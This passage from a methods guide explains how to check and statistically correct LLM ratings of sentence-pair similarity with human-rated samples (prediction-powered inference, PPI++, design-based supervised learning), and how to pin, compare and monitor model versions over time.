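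Suppose two versions rate 1,000 sentence pairs and differ by more than one point on 200 of them. People rate those 200, and the researcher uses the average of the two versions for the other 800. This saves four-fifths of the human work, but the two versions may have made the same mistake on some of the 800.

To estimate how often that happens, people should also rate a random sample of the 800. If two of 50 ratings are badly wrong, the best estimate for all 800 is 4%, or 32 pairs, with a wide 95% interval of about 4 to 110 pairs. If even 32 errors would be too many, the researcher can send more pairs to people, such as all those where the versions differ by more than half a point.

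### Correcting the model's results with a human-rated sample

A biased model may be good enough if the researcher needs only an overall figure, such as the average similarity of 10,000 pairs, and doesn't need every rating to be right. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this approach as accepting that the model is biased and correcting for it statistically.

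The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. People rate a random sample of the items, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error on that sample from its average rating. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is:

corrected average = model's average − average of (model's rating − human rating) in the sample

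Suppose the model's average for 10,000 pairs is 3.1. On 100 pairs that people also rated, the model's ratings are 0.3 points too high on average. The corrected average is 3.1 − 0.3 = 2.8.

The researcher could also use the 100 human ratings alone. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for their average is about 0.29 points either way. If the model's ratings have the same standard deviation and correlate with the human ones at 0.85, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the interval for the corrected average is about 0.16 points either way.

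A poor model can make the estimate worse than using the human ratings alone. If the human and model ratings have the same variance and correlate at r, the variance of the model's errors is 2(1 − r) times that variance, so the correction helps only if r is above 0.5. A refined method, PPI++, avoids this problem by multiplying the model's ratings by a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the model is useless. The table shows how many human ratings alone would give the same precision as 100 human ratings combined with a very large number of model ratings.

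| Correlation between model and people | Basic method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.85 | 333 | 360 |

Versions can also be compared by how strongly their ratings correlate with human ratings. If one version has a correlation of 0.85 and another 0.70, each human rating provides nearly twice as much information when combined with the first version's ratings. A version that rates every pair a point too high is at no disadvantage, because the correction removes a constant error.

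The researcher has to estimate the weight from the sample, so the method is unreliable when the sample is very small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a program for such corrections. The program requires at least 15 human-labelled items to run, but a precise result needs far more.

The sample must also be random, at least for the basic method. The 200 pairs on which two versions disagreed would be a bad sample, because the model's errors on them are probably larger than usual. *Metric Match* (2026) does choose texts deliberately, but for a different purpose. It aims to estimate a model's agreement with people from as few human ratings as possible.

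Design-based supervised learning lets researchers send more of the difficult pairs to people, as long as every pair has a known chance of being chosen. It divides each model error by that chance. Suppose difficult pairs have a 50% chance of going to people and the rest have a 5% chance. An error on a difficult pair counts twice, and an error on any other pair counts 20 times, because each of those checked pairs represents 19 others that nobody checked. The same human ratings can correct the average and replace the model's ratings of difficult pairs.

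Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a similar one on their social science tasks. Both reduced false positives to the intended rate, but they also increased the share of real effects that were missed by up to 60 percentage points, probably because an accurate margin of error is wide when there are few human labels. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. When a false positive would be the worst outcome, a small human-rated sample may therefore be safer than a much larger set of uncorrected model ratings.

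### Fixing a version and testing its replacement

A product name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different releases over time. Barbarestani and colleagues didn't specify a dated release, and they acknowledge that nobody is likely to reproduce their exact figures. A researcher should use a dated release if the company offers one, and record the release's full name, the date, the prompt and the settings.

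Even a dated release may be withdrawn. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that companies can retrain or retire closed models at any time, which makes later comparisons impossible. A researcher can keep a copy of an open model and use it for as long as the hardware and software to run it are available. In JUDGE-BENCH, the best open models were not far behind GPT-4o, so for a long project an unchanging copy of an open model may be the better choice, even if it is slightly less accurate.

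A researcher using a closed model should keep the human-rated test items and all the old version's ratings of them. A new version can then rate the same items and be compared with the old one, even if the old one is no longer available. The comparison should include agreement with people, coverage, invented details and how often each rating occurs, since even two versions from one company can distribute their ratings very differently, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 do.

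Only the items that one version rates correctly and the other rates incorrectly show which is more accurate. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of texts, the new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and gets 6 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss of 6 could easily be due to chance, since it is only 6/√18, or about 1.4, standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of six percentage points, a researcher would need about 400 pairs, assuming that results still changed on 18% of them. A test on 100 pairs can therefore detect a large drop in accuracy but can't show that two versions are equally good.

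A new version also needs its own cut-offs and corrections. If a project changes versions halfway through, a rise in similarity between the earlier and later texts might come from the change of model. Rating all the texts again with the new version avoids this problem. If that is too expensive, the new version can rate a random sample of the earlier texts to show how much the scores have shifted.

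A company may also change a model without changing its name. To detect this, a researcher can send the same 50 pairs every month and compare the scores. Some scores will differ even if the model hasn't changed, because a model often gives the same pair a different score the second time. Running the 50 pairs several times at the start shows how much variation is normal.

Every test should check for answers that a program can't read. When Barbarestani and colleagues applied their best prompt to 2,637 texts, the model gave no usable label for 39 of them, and the program counted these as attacks. If a new version refuses more often or phrases its answers differently, such a program would make it look as if the texts had changed.
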